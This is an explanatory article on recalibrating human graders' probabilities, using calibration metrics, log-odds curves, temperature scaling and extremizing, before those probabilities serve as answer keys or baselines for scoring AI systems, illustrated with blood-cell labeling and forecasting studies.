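# Recalibrating human graders' probabilities before using them to score AI systems

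## Graders' probabilities and how they enter an AI evaluation

Most evaluations of AI systems compare the system's answers with an answer key. Where no key exists, evaluators ask people, called graders, to judge each item, which may be an image, an answer, or a pair of research proposals. Evaluators often ask for a number as well as a verdict, either how likely an answer is to be right or how sure the grader is of their own judgment.

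Graders' probabilities tend to be off in systematic ways. For example, a grader may be right only three times in four when they say 95%, or may say about 50% on cases they almost always get right. Forecasting researchers have developed corrections for such habits. A recalibration curve maps each stated probability to a better one, extremizing moves an average of several people's probabilities further from 50%, and track-record weighting gives more weight to people who did well before. Applying any of these to graders changes the standard the AI system is scored against, and so its score. A correction improves the evaluation if graders disagree because some of them are wrong, but it erases disagreement the evaluation should have kept if the item is one on which competent people differ.

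### Why some evaluations have no key

Pathologists who classify bone marrow cells under a microscope can disagree enough to matter for patients. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) points out that a system that scores 94% on such labels does not necessarily match clinical reality 94% of the time. Specialists also disagree when they examine tissue instead of images, although dermatologists treat tissue examination as the gold standard. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of 60 melanoma cases at three Spanish hospitals, in which specialists examining tissue agreed with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

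Other fields have no better test than human judgment. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tests whether AI models can tell strong AI safety research proposals from weak ones. There is no outcome to check such a verdict against, so the benchmark's answer key for its 92 pairs of proposals is based on the preferences of ten safety researchers.

### Where the numbers enter

A grader's probability can become the reference value, meaning the number or label against which evaluators score the AI system. Evaluators usually take a majority vote, which gives an image that six of ten experts call positive the same label as one that all ten call positive. Lionetti and colleagues would keep the fraction, 0.6. Suppose one AI system gives the six-of-ten image a 60% chance of being positive and another gives it 95%. Measured by squared distance from the majority label of 1, the first system's error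 is 0.16 and the second's is 0.0025, so the second scores better. Measured from 0.6, the first system's error is 0 and the second's is about 0.12, so the first scores better. Lionetti and colleagues used ranking metrics instead of squared distances, and the choice of label still changed which model came out best on several skin-lesion and chest X-ray tasks.

Researchers sometimes use graders' probabilities to check a reference value from another source. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) compared labels from a crowd with the average probability that three experts per dataset gave for an object belonging to a given class. Clear cases averaged roughly 0.75 to 0.85, ambiguous ones 0.4 to 0.5, and wrong labels 0.15 to 0.3. The paper treats this as a good match, and it may be, but 0.8 is oddly low for a clear case. Either the experts had real doubts about these objects, or they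 were reluctant to write 100%. The averages don't show which, and correcting for reluctance would introduce error if the doubts were real.

Graders' probabilities also set the human baseline, the performance an AI system has to beat. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) put 200 questions to 15 models, scored their stated confidence, and found two that did better than its human tester. In *GRACE*, Sung, Fleisig and colleagues (2025) had 17 human trivia teams and three GPT-4-generation models buzz in on questions whose clues grew steadily easier. They concluded that the humans were less accurate than the models but generally better calibrated, though those models are now long out of date.

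ForecastBench, a benchmark of predictions about real events, compares AI systems with the median forecast of superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported that superforecasters were still ahead. By July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* rated several AI systems as equal to them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human forecasts all date from one round in 2024. Good Judgment, a superforecasting company, has an interest in the answer, but its point about the date is fair, and the institute had itself planned a new human round for fall 2026.

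A grader's stated confidence can also decide how much a judgment counts, or whether it counts. The researchers in TASTE rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong, and the benchmark kept only pairs for which one researcher reported strong confidence on both proposals. Weights can also come from measured accuracy, which *Boosting wisdom of the crowd for medical image annotation* used to improve the crowd's labels. Self-reported confidence is less reliable, because individuals vary widely in how well their expressed uncertainty matches their record, as *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (2023) found. One grader's "strong" may therefore be no more reliable than another's "medium". The same paper argues that forcing people to sound certain when they are not may be worse.

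One evaluation can use graders in all of these ways. TASTE uses researchers' preferences as the reference value and their confidence as the filter. Its human baseline is how often other researchers agree with the resulting answer key, an estimated 77%, compared with 60% for the best model.

### Calibration and discrimination

A grader is well calibrated if their stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 70% of the claims they give a 70% probability are true. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) uses the example of weather forecasts, where it should rain on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast of rain. Checking a grader's calibration requires gold items, which are items whose correct answers are already known.

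Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Improving crowdsourcing for AI through cognitive-inspired data engineering*, showed 400 online workers images of white blood cells and asked for the probability that each was a blast cell, a kind that matters in diagnosing leukemia. Suppose a grader rates 50 gold images this way and uses only five probabilities, ten times each.

| Stated probability | Images | Blast cells among them | Observed frequency | Gap |
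|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 2 | 20% | 10 points |
| 30% | 10 | 4 | 40% | 10 points |
| 50% | 10 | 5 | 50% | 0 points |
| 70% | 10 | 6 | 60% | 10 points |
| 90% | 10 | 7 | 70% | 20 points |

A reliability diagram plots these rows as five points, with the stated probability along the bottom and the observed frequency up the side. A perfectly calibrated grader's points would lie on the diagonal. This grader's points start above the diagonal on the left, cross it at 50% and end well below it on the right. The grader is overconfident, since both "almost certainly not" and "almost certainly" are too strong.

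The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number, the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency, weighted by the number of items in each bin. The bins here hold equal numbers of items, so the ECE is (10 + 10 + 0 + 10 + 20) / 5 = 10 points, or 0.10.

Real graders use many different values, so someone has to choose the bins, and that choice can change the ECE considerably. In Pavlovic's worked example, nine predictions in five bins give an ECE of 0.104. Sorting the same nine into ten bins gives about 0.18, or 0.24 if a prediction of exactly 70% goes into the upper bin instead of the lower one. An ECE from a few dozen gold items may therefore be unreliable.

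The Brier score is the squared difference between a probability and the outcome, coded as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower scores are better, and calculating them doesn't require bins. A grader who says 90% scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the cell is a blast and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it is not. The average over the 50 images above is 0.234, only slightly better than the 0.25 this grader would have scored by answering 50% every time. Brier scores from different sets of questions are hard to compare because some sets are easier than others. For example, GPT-4.5 had the best model score on ForecastBench in October 2025, 0.101, but we can't infer from that how it would do on blood cells.

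A good grader needs both calibration and discrimination, which is the ability to give true items higher probabilities than false ones. A grader can have either without the other. Guthrie and Franck (2024), in *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions*, note that home teams won 53% of National Hockey League games in the 2020–21 season. A forecaster who said 53% before every game would have been well calibrated but would not have helped anyone tell which games the home team was more likely to win. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) similarly notes that an AI model whose confidence always equals its overall accuracy has an ECE of zero.

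The common measure of discrimination is AUROC, the chance that the grader gave a randomly chosen true item a higher number than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting half. Random guessing scores 0.5, perfect separation scores 1, and the blood-cell grader scores 0.69.

A correction that keeps a grader's probabilities in the same order cannot change AUROC. Guthrie and Franck demonstrated this with a fake forecaster whose 868 hockey predictions were random numbers between 26% and 77%. Their fitted correction narrowed the range to between 51% and 56% and reduced the ECE from 0.124 to 0.021, but the AUROC stayed at 0.51, about the level expected from chance.

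The Brier score mixes both qualities, and a standard decomposition separates them:

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty

Miscalibration is the average squared gap in the reliability diagram. Resolution measures how far the observed frequencies in the bins spread from the base rate, the share of all items for which the answer is yes (48% here). Uncertainty depends only on the base rate. For the blood-cell grader, the sum is 0.014 − 0.030 + 0.250 = 0.234. Perfectly correcting the stated probabilities would remove the 0.014 and leave 0.220. This small gain can change how the grader ranks against an AI system. A system with a Brier score of 0.225 on the same images would beat the grader before correction but not after.

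The psychological research that Epping and colleagues review supports asking people for probabilities and correcting them, rather than asking for yes-or-no labels. People's probabilities rarely equal their chance of being right, but they rise with it, so they contain information that a yes-or-no label leaves out.

Most corrections operate on log odds instead of percentages. The log odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)). For 80% that is ln(0.8 / 0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39. A probability of 50% has log odds of 0, and 20% has −1.39. A percentage point means more near 0% or 100%, and log odds reflect this. Going from 50% to 51% adds 0.04, while going from 98% to 99% adds 0.70. Log odds also keep corrected probabilities between 0% and 100%. For example, doubling the log odds of 80% gives 2.77, which converts back to 94%. An answer of exactly 0% or 100% has infinite log odds, so analysts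 have to move such answers slightly toward 50% before correcting them.

### What a grader's "70%" can mean

All of this arithmetic assumes that a grader's stated probability is about something that is either true or false, but graders do not always use numbers that way.

A pathologist who gives 70% to "this cell is cancerous" is estimating the chance that a fact holds, and the 70% reflects what the pathologist cannot tell from the image. A moderator who gives 70% to "people would call this comment toxic" may instead mean a vote share, with seven in ten readers saying yes. Perspective API, a widely used service for scoring online comments, presents its scores this way, so a toxicity score of 0.8 means that eight in ten readers would call the comment toxic. (The service shuts down at the end of 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.) A reviewer who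 calls an argument 70% correct probably means the degree to which it holds up, and may have no doubt about which parts do. The overall scores from 1 to 5 in TASTE are also degrees, not probabilities.

*Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* (Baan, Fernández and colleagues, 2024) shows how easily the first two are confused. Researchers commonly explain calibration by saying that an event with a probability of 70% should occur 70% of the time. The "event" could be a prediction turning out correct or a person choosing a certain label. The paper is about the probabilities that language models produce, but instructions to graders have the same ambiguity. Graders can interpret "How likely is it that this comment is toxic?" in any of the three ways, so two graders who both write 70% may mean different things.

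The meanings also call for different evidence. If a grader's 70% is a probability, checking its calibration takes many cells, because a single cell can't show that it was miscalibrated. If it is a vote share, it can be checked for a single comment, provided that enough people read the comment and vote. Pavlovic describes this as a separate, stricter notion of calibration, and a resource-intensive one because it needs many judgments per item. If the 70% is a degree of correctness, checking it takes a rubric that defines what 70% correct means. Finding out which meaning a grader had in mind requires separate tests.

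Forecasting researchers built their recalibration methods for probabilities that something is true. A candidate either wins an election or loses it, so the final answer is 0 or 100%, and raising a well-founded 70% to 85% can bring it closer to that answer. But if the 70% is the share of readers who would call a comment toxic, and that share is correct, raising it to 85% introduces a 15-point error.

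### Where the corrections come from

The corrections grew out of the old practical problem of combining several conflicting forecasts into one, which Neyman (2024) illustrates with weather forecasts in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*. Meteorologists and statisticians supplied the scoring tools, beginning with Glenn Brier's score in 1950. Psychologists studying how people perceive probability used the log-odds adjustment to describe typical distortions. The geopolitical forecasting tournaments of the 2010s, in which many volunteers assigned probabilities to questions about world events, brought the two kinds of work together. Guthrie and Franck list the main papers on adjusting the combined forecasts as Turner and colleagues (2014), Baron and colleagues (2014), and Atanasov and colleagues (2017). Tournaments suited this work because every question had a deadline, after which the organizers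 knew the answer and could see whose probabilities had been too extreme or not extreme enough. An AI evaluation without an answer key has no such deadline, so it has to get its known answers from gold items.

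## Recalibration curves fitted on items with known answers

If a grader's 90% has meant about 70% on gold items, an evaluator can read their next 90% as 70% too. A recalibration curve extends this idea to every probability the grader might state, including ones they never used on a gold item. The most common version is a straight line in log odds:

logit f(p) = a · logit(p) + b

Here p is the stated probability, f(p) is the corrected one, and logit(p) is the log odds of p. Researchers call this the linear-in-log-odds curve.

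The slope, a, controls how spread out the answers are. An overconfident grader needs a slope below 1, which pulls answers toward the middle, and an underconfident grader needs a slope above 1. The intercept, b, shifts every answer in the same direction. A grader who tends to see blast cells that aren't there needs a negative b, and one who tends to overlook them needs a positive b. When a = 1 and b = 0, the curve leaves the answers unchanged.

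Suppose a = 1.5 and b = 0.5, and the grader says 60%. The log odds of 60% are 0.41. Multiplying by 1.5 gives 0.61, adding 0.5 gives 1.11, and converting back gives 75%. The same steps turn 20% into about 17% and 30% into about 32%. The effects of the slope and the intercept cancel out at about 27%, so this curve lowers answers below that point and raises answers above it. It also turns 45% into 55%, so a correction can change a grader's verdict from no to yes while keeping all their answers in the same order.

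Analysts usually choose a and b by maximum likelihood. For each gold item, the corrected probability of the right answer is f(p) if the answer was yes and 1 − f(p) if it was no. Analysts multiply these probabilities over all the gold items and find the a and b that maximize the product. As Guthrie and Franck point out, this is a form of logistic regression, the standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. They explain that the intercept brings the average corrected probability into line with the share of yes answers among the gold items, while the slope spreads the probabilities out or draws them in, depending on how well the grader distinguished yes items from no items.

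For the blood-cell grader from the previous section, maximum likelihood gives a slope of about 0.50 and an intercept of about −0.09. The curve turns 90% into 73% and 10% into 23%, and the grader's Brier score improves from 0.234 to 0.221, almost as much as it would with a perfect correction. These figures make the curve look slightly better than it is, since they come from the same 50 images used to fit it.

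Probabilities of exactly 0% or 100% can distort the fit, depending on how far the analyst moves them toward 50%. Replacing 0% with 1% gives log odds of −4.6, while replacing it with 0.1% gives −6.9. If the correct answer to the item is yes, using 0.1% lowers the slope more.

### Simpler and more flexible curves

Machine learning researchers often use temperature scaling, which has only one parameter, the temperature T. For a yes-or-no question, the analyst raises p and 1 − p to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The corrected odds are then the original odds to the power 1/T. Taking logarithms gives

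logit f(p) = (1/T) · logit(p)

Temperature scaling is the linear-in-log-odds curve with a = 1/T and b = 0. A temperature above 1 moves probabilities toward 50%, and a temperature below 1 moves them away from it. An answer of 50% stays at 50% and no other answer crosses it, so temperature scaling cannot change a verdict or correct a grader who says yes too often.

Isotonic regression drops the straight line and requires only that a higher stated probability never receive a lower corrected one. Under that condition, the analyst chooses the corrected values closest to the gold answers in squared error. If observed frequencies already rise with stated probabilities, the corrected values are the observed frequencies. If two neighboring groups are out of order, the analyst merges them and gives both their combined frequency. For example, suppose six of the ten images rated 30% had been blast cells,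 and only five of the ten rated 50%. Both groups would then get 55%.

All three methods give similar results for the blood-cell grader.

| Stated | Observed on gold items | Temperature scaling (T ≈ 2) | Linear in log odds | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 25% | 23% | 20% |
| 30% | 40% | 40% | 37% | 40% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 48% | 50% |
| 70% | 60% | 60% | 58% | 60% |
| 90% | 70% | 75% | 73% | 70% |

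Isotonic regression matches the gold items exactly, but that is little reason to prefer it when each value is based on ten images. If the grader had also rated three images at 95%, and all three had been blast cells, isotonic regression would correct 95% to 100%, a certainty that three images cannot justify. The method makes more sense when there are many hundreds of gold items and a straight line is clearly the wrong shape, as with a grader who is well calibrated below 50% and badly overconfident above it.

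*On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (Singer, Arab and colleagues, 2026) uses temperature scaling, partly because it has only one parameter and so is harder to overfit. The paper applies it to combined labels from 39 datasets in which people had labeled images, comments and other items. Vote shares were underconfident, meaning that an answer with 70% of the votes was right more than 70% of the time. Dawid-Skene, a statistical model that estimates each grader's error rates along with the answers, was overconfident. Temperature scaling reduced the average expected calibration error (ECE) of Dawid-Skene from 13.6 to 5.9 percentage points, but that of vote shares only from 12.0 to 10.6.

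One possible reason for the small gain is that temperature scaling leaves a unanimous vote at 100%, whatever the temperature. Singer and colleagues did better by averaging the vote shares with the Dawid-Skene estimates before scaling, which reduced the error to 8.5 points. All of these methods assume that each item has one true answer, so they do not apply when the evaluation is meant to measure the vote share itself.

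The slope-only correction also works on AI systems. Hegeman, Hasan and colleagues (*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration*, 2026) applied it to a blood-cell classifier that was right about 94% of the time but expressed much less certainty than that. The correction reduced the miscalibration part of the classifier's Brier score from 0.036 to 0.005. The classifier's accuracy stayed the same because the correction moved no probability across 50%.

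### Correcting each person or correcting the average

Most evaluations combine several graders' answers, so the analyst has to decide whether to correct the individual answers, the average or both. The argument for correcting individual answers is that people use numbers differently. If one grader has a slope of 0.5 and another a slope of 1, the first grader's 90% and the second's 75% both become 75%. The two graders read the evidence the same way and differed only in how they used the scale.

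The order of correcting and averaging matters because the recalibration curve bends when plotted in ordinary probabilities. Suppose two graders say 50% and 90%, and both need a slope of 2 and no intercept in log odds. Correcting them individually gives 50% and 98.8%, which average 74%. Averaging first gives 70%, which the curve turns into 84%. Averaging log odds instead of probabilities gives 90% in either order, because the correction is a straight line in log odds. In practice, the analyst would fit a different slope for each procedure, so the gaps would be smaller.

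*Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* (Han and Budescu, 2022) describes the main comparison of these options, which Turner and colleagues made in 2014 with forecasts from a geopolitical tournament. Correcting each forecast and then averaging the log odds worked best, improving the Brier score over 176 questions by about 27% compared with a plain average. Averaging first and then correcting improved it by 22%, and correcting first and then averaging the probabilities improved it by 20%.

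This result mostly favors averaging log odds over averaging probabilities, though even that is uncertain, since the 95% interval around the 22% figure ran from about 9% to 35%. People sometimes take the result as evidence for correcting individuals first, but everyone shared one curve in these three versions, and with a shared curve the order of correcting and averaging makes no difference once the averaging is in log odds.

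Han and Budescu studied a case in which separate curves were impractical. They used the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters, in which 99 experts predicted inflation, growth and unemployment between 2001 and 2017, with different people answering at different times. They looked for a single slope to apply to everyone's forecasts for the current year. The slope that would have worked best for the group's average forecast a year earlier improved 79% of individual forecasts, while the median of the slopes that would have worked best for each forecaster improved 72%. Fitting a curve to an average seems to give a steadier result than fitting curves to a collection of individuals.

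### A field experiment on rare blood cells

In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), Epping, Caplin and colleagues, who also ran the blood-cell study in the previous section, tested both levels of correction in a working labeling operation. They wanted to reduce the prevalence effect, people's tendency to miss things that are rare. In earlier data from students, they found that individuals missed 51% of blast cells when only one image in ten showed one. A majority vote of seven students did slightly worse, because voting helps when each person is more likely to be right than wrong, and these students were more likely to miss a blast cell than to spot it.

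The main experiment ran on DiagnosUs, an app where people compete for small prizes by labeling medical images. The researchers randomly divided 532 images into 300 to be scored and 232 gold images. To make blast cells rare, they added rotated copies of the other cells until blast cells were 20% of the scored images. A third of the images each person saw were gold, and people received feedback only on those. The 290 participants fell into four groups, two that answered yes or no and two that gave probabilities. In each pair, blast cells were 20% of the gold images for one group and 50% for the other.

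The researchers then fitted a linear-in-log-odds curve to each person's probabilities, using that person's gold images. To make a crowd label, they averaged nine randomly chosen answers for an image. Finally, they fitted a second curve to the averages for the gold images and applied it to the averages for the scored images. A label above 50% counted as "blast". The table shows approximate results for the groups with 20% gold images.

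| Label | Blast cells missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One person, uncorrected | 35–40% | 10–15% |
| One person, corrected | 60% | 3% |
| Nine people, share answering yes | 28% | below 3% |
| Nine people, each corrected, then averaged | 55% | below 3% |
| Nine people, each corrected, then the average corrected | 9% | 3% |

Correcting individual graders' probabilities made them miss far more blast cells, but correcting the average as well produced the best labels in the experiment. In a batch of 100 images with 20 blast cells, labels with both corrections would miss about two, compared with eleven for labels with only the individual correction.

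The individual result is roughly what good calibration should produce when blast cells are rare, even though it looks like a failure. Suppose a cell's appearance is three times as likely for a blast as for a non-blast. At a 20% base rate, the odds start at 1 to 4, and the evidence raises them to 3 to 4, a probability of 43%. A well-calibrated grader should say 43%, which the 50% cutoff counts as a "no". Before correction, the grader might have said 60% and been counted as catching the cell, but would also have raised more false alarms. Epping and colleagues add that individual curves can overcorrect when each person has seen only a modest number of gold images. They report only misses and false alarms for individuals, so we can't tell how much of the change came from good calibration and how much from overcorrection.

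Averages of calibrated probabilities are underconfident, by a general theorem. Nine answers of 43% average 43%, but nine people who each noticed something suspicious are usually better evidence than one. In one example set of labels, about three-quarters of the images with averages between 29% and 43% were blast cells. The second curve, fitted to the gold averages, moved many of those images above 50%. How far it should move them depends on how much the graders' evidence overlaps, since all nine are looking at the same picture. The gold averages already reflect that overlap, so the analyst doesn't have to guess it.

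With the second correction, averaging answers from a larger crowd steadily reduced misses, but without it misses stayed at around 55% whatever the crowd size.

Two other changes helped without any curve. Asking for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers substantially reduced crowd misses in the groups with 20% gold images. Raising the share of blast cells among the gold images to 50% made people more willing to say "blast", which balanced misses and false alarms more evenly. Individual correction made little difference to either error in those groups. The composition of the gold set therefore affected how people graded as well as the curves fitted to their answers.

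The experiment did not include labels for which the researchers corrected only the average and not the individual answers, so we don't know whether the first correction contributed anything to the 9%.

Epping and colleagues also trained image classifiers on each of the eight kinds of label, from four methods and two gold sets. They tested the classifiers against the true answers on held-out images. A classifier scored against the corrected labels could have looked better just by copying them. With 20% gold images, the classifiers trained on doubly corrected labels missed the fewest blast cells and had by far the lowest ECE. Those trained on labels with only the individual correction had the highest ECE. Training sometimes reduced the labels' faults. For example, yes-or-no labels missed 28% of blast cells, while classifiers trained on them missed 24%. But every group of classifiers was less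 well calibrated than its labels, so the classifiers still needed calibrating even when their labels had been corrected. The corrected labels were also closer to the truth but not necessarily closer to how unsure people had felt, which matters for some evaluations.

### When gold items differ from scored items

A curve fitted on gold items is useful only if graders make the same kinds of mistakes on the scored items. In the DiagnosUs experiment this was close to guaranteed, because the researchers split a single pool of images at random. A random split isn't possible when an evaluation lacks an answer key. Its gold items are the ones whose answers someone was able to establish, and they may differ from the rest for that reason.

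One common difference is the base rate. Suppose half the gold items are blast cells and the fitted curve gives a particular image 70%. If only 20% of the scored images are blast cells, the same appearance is weaker grounds for saying "blast". The odds of 70% are 7 to 3, or 2.33. Moving from a 50% to a 20% base rate divides the starting odds by four, which leaves 0.58, or a probability of about 37%. On the log-odds scale, the analyst only needs to change the intercept:

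new b = b + logit(base rate of scored items) − logit(base rate of gold items)

In this example the change is −1.39. Forgetting it would leave the corrected probability 33 points too high.

The formula assumes that the evidence is equally informative in both sets, so blast cells must look the same in the scored images as in the gold images, and so must other cells. It also assumes that graders haven't already adjusted for prevalence. If a grader has lowered their answer to 37% because they know blast cells are rare in the scored set, applying the formula would lower it again, to 13%. The prevalence effect suggests that people adjust, although not always by the right amount.

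An evaluator also needs to find out the base rate of items that have no answer key. They may have to pay experts to settle a random sample of these items, and that sample would then make a better gold set than the old one.

The DiagnosUs groups with 50% gold images had this mismatch, since blast cells made up only 20% of the scored images. Epping and colleagues applied the same curves without a base-rate adjustment, and double correction still gave the best-calibrated labels in those groups. So a mismatch of this size does not always ruin a correction, though an adjustment might have improved the labels further.

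A difference in difficulty between the items used to fit the curve and the items being graded is harder to fix. People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. Part of this effect may be a statistical artifact. If a grader is right only half the time on hard yes-or-no questions, any confidence above 50% will count as overconfidence. Whatever the cause, a curve fitted on easy items will correct graders' probabilities wrongly on hard ones.

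Suppose a grader is 80% sure of every verdict, but is right on 90% of easy items and 65% of hard ones. If the items with known answers are all easy, the grader looks underconfident, and the fitted slope is about 1.6, which turns 80% into 90%. This matches the grader's accuracy on easy items, but on hard items it increases the grader's overconfidence from 15 percentage points to 25.

Gold items are often easy because of how researchers choose them. In the experiment by Hegeman and colleagues, the known answer for each blood-cell image was the unanimous verdict of three specialists. This gives reliable answers but leaves out images on which the specialists would have disagreed. An evaluator can therefore learn little from a curve fitted on the unanimous images about how much to trust a grader on a contested one. It would help to include some gold items that looked ambiguous until a laboratory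 test or a later outcome settled them. In some fields no such items exist. In TASTE, for example, a curve fitted on the answer key would correct graders toward the opinions of other experts.

Graders' calibration can also change over time. Hegeman and colleagues asked 300 novices for the probability that each image showed a blast cell, first with feedback and later without it. In between, the novices practiced with an AI system's predictions, which one group saw as cautious probabilities, another as confident probabilities, and the third as yes-or-no answers. All three groups began very overconfident, with average slopes of about 0.28, which recalibrates an answer of 90% to about 65%. In the group that saw cautious probabilities, the average slope rose to about 0.55, which recalibrates 90% to about 77%. The slope barely changed in the other two groups.

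Seeing the cautious AI's predictions changed these participants' judgments much as a recalibration curve would have. Their judgments became less extreme, but the study found no clear sign that they had become better than the other groups at telling the cells apart. A curve fitted in the first phase would therefore have overcorrected their judgments in the last one. Graders who regularly see AI predictions may need new gold items from time to time, even if their task stays the same.

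An old curve can make forecasts much worse, as it did for some of the economic forecasts that Han and Budescu studied. For forecasts of the current year, a slope from the previous year lowered the average error on all three indicators. On their version of the Brier score, for example, the error for growth fell from 0.186 to 0.127. For longer forecasts, the old slopes mostly increased the error. The error for inflation in the year after next rose from 0.275 to 0.365. Forecasters have to wait years for the answers to long-range questions, so the slope comes from a period that may no longer resemble the present. In most AI evaluations, researchers can collect new gold items much faster, provided someone can determine the answers.

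### When each grader has few gold items

Fifty gold items don't determine an individual grader's curve very well. The fitted slope for the blood-cell grader was 0.50, with a standard error of about 0.22, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.08 to 0.92. Across that interval, the grader's 90% could mean anything from barely more than 50% to 87%. Four times as many gold items would halve the width of the interval. Hegeman and colleagues note that it often takes 100 or more judgments to estimate how miscalibrated one person is.

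Rare events make this worse, because the fit needs enough items of both kinds. Participants on DiagnosUs had to rate at least 200 images to qualify for a prize. Someone who stopped there would have seen about 67 gold images, and only about 13 blast cells among them in the groups where 20% of gold images showed one. A couple of unlucky answers on those 13 could move the curve noticeably.

With very few items, maximum likelihood can fail to estimate the slope. Suppose a grader rates ten gold items and gives every true one more than 50% and every false one less. The likelihood then keeps growing as the slope increases, so no slope is best. The software will either report an error or return a huge slope, which would turn a cautious grader's 60% into nearly 100% and 40% into nearly 0%.

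The usual remedy is partial pooling, which treats each grader's slope as a draw from the group's distribution of slopes. The fewer gold items a grader has answered, the closer their estimated curve is to the group's. For example, suppose slopes in a group average 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.2. The blood-cell grader's own estimate of 0.50 would get slightly less than half the weight, and the pooled slope would be about 0.66. Ignoring the small intercept, their 90% would become about 81% instead of 75%. Hegeman and colleagues used partial pooling to estimate their participants' curves.

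Individual curves may not be worth the trouble, even with pooling. Turner and colleagues tried a partially pooled version of their best method, and it improved on a plain average by about 28%, compared with about 27% for the version with one curve for everyone. The single-curve version was more accurate on 74% of the questions. Many of those forecasters had answered only a few questions, so there was little individual history to use. Individual curves might well help more in an evaluation with a small, stable team of graders and hundreds of gold items each. The evaluator can check by setting aside some gold items, fitting both kinds of curve on the rest, and comparing their Brier scores on the items set aside.

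## Extremizing an average of graders' probabilities

In the DiagnosUs experiment, the best labels came from correcting both each person's probabilities and the average of nine people's. Forecasting researchers often make a simpler adjustment called extremizing, which moves the average forecast further from 50% or some other starting point.

The usual formula multiplies the average log odds by a factor d:

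logit(extremized probability) = d · average of logit(p)

Extremizing multiplies the graders' average log odds by a factor d. If the average is 0.41, which corresponds to a probability of 60%, then d = 3 raises it to 1.22, or about 77%. A factor of 1 changes nothing, and a factor below 1 moves the average toward 50%, which some researchers call antiextremizing.

Extremizing applies the slope-only recalibration curve from the previous section to an average of graders' probabilities. Recalibration uses the curve to correct a grader's miscalibration, but extremizing is supposed to help even if every grader is perfectly calibrated.

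### Why averages are too cautious

Baron and colleagues (2014) gave two reasons for extremizing, noise and missing evidence.

Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022) explain in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that noise, or random error, pulls high probabilities down and low ones up because probabilities cannot go below 0% or above 100%. Suppose the evidence justifies 95%, and two graders misjudge it by 1.5 in log odds, one in each direction. They say 99% and 81%, which average 90%. Averaging the log odds instead would cancel the errors and give 95%. So noise is mostly a reason to average log odds, and an analyst who already does that has less need to extremize.

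A separate problem is that each grader may have seen only part of the evidence, and should hedge accordingly. If several graders lean the same way for different reasons, someone who knew all their reasons could be more confident than any of them, but averaging their probabilities preserves their hedging. Satopää and colleagues (2022) found support for this in four years of geopolitical forecasts. Simple averaging improved accuracy almost entirely by reducing noise, while prediction markets and some statistical methods also extracted more information from the forecasters.

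Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) proved that an average of calibrated probability forecasts is underconfident whenever the forecasts differ. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (Satopää and Ungar, 2015) extended the result to forecasts of any quantity.

For example, suppose half of a set of items are true. One grader can't tell which and always says 50%. Another says 90% for half the items, 90% of which are true, and 10% for the rest, 10% of which are true. Both graders are calibrated. Their average is always 70% or 30%, but the items that average 70% are true 90% of the time.

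Let Y be the outcome (1 or 0), X₁ and X₂ the two graders' probabilities, and A their average. If a grader is calibrated, a share X of the items given probability X are true, so the mean of X · Y over many items equals the mean of X². If both graders are calibrated, the mean of A · Y therefore equals the mean of (X₁² + X₂²)/2. If A were calibrated too, the mean of A · Y would also equal the mean of A². But the average of two squares is larger than the square of the average unless the two numbers are equal, so A cannot be calibrated if the graders ever differ. In the example, the mean of A · Y is 0.33 and the mean of A² is 0.29. Because the mean of A · Y is larger, outcomes change faster than A does, which makes A underconfident.

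The theorem applies to a set of items as a whole, so the average may still be too extreme on some of them. It also doesn't determine how far to extremize.

### How much evidence the graders share

Suppose two experts start from 50%, look at some evidence, and both say 2/3. The right combined answer depends on what they looked at.

If they saw the same evidence, the answer is 2/3, because the second expert adds nothing.

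*Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) gives an example in which two experts see different evidence. A coin's chance of landing heads is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Each expert sees a different toss, and both tosses are heads. Each expert should put the probability of heads on another toss at 2/3, but someone who had seen both tosses should put it at 3/4.

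The answer can be higher still. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2015) gives an example in which someone picks a coin at random from a basket holding a fair coin and a two-headed one, and experts estimate the probability that it is two-headed. Heads is twice as likely from the two-headed coin, so one head raises the odds from even to 2 to 1, a probability of 2/3. A second head from a separate toss doubles the odds again, to 4 to 1, or 4/5. The tosses are independent given the answer, meaning that once we know which coin it is, the result of one toss doesn't help us predict the other.

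| What the two experts saw | Right answer | Factor d that produces it |
|---|---|---|
| The same evidence | 67% | 1 |
| Different tosses of a coin of unknown bias | 75% | 1.58 |
| Evidence that is independent given the answer | 80% | 2 |

When the graders' evidence is independent given the answer, d equals the number of graders. If ten such graders all said 60%, the extremized probability would be 98%. Less extremizing is justified for the coin of unknown bias, because even someone who knew the bias exactly could not be sure of the next toss.

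An analyst who has only the two answers of 2/3 can't tell which row of the table applies. Even if both experts received the same material, they may have used different parts of it. Satopää and colleagues describe two forecasters at the same campaign speech, one listening to the content and the other watching the audience.

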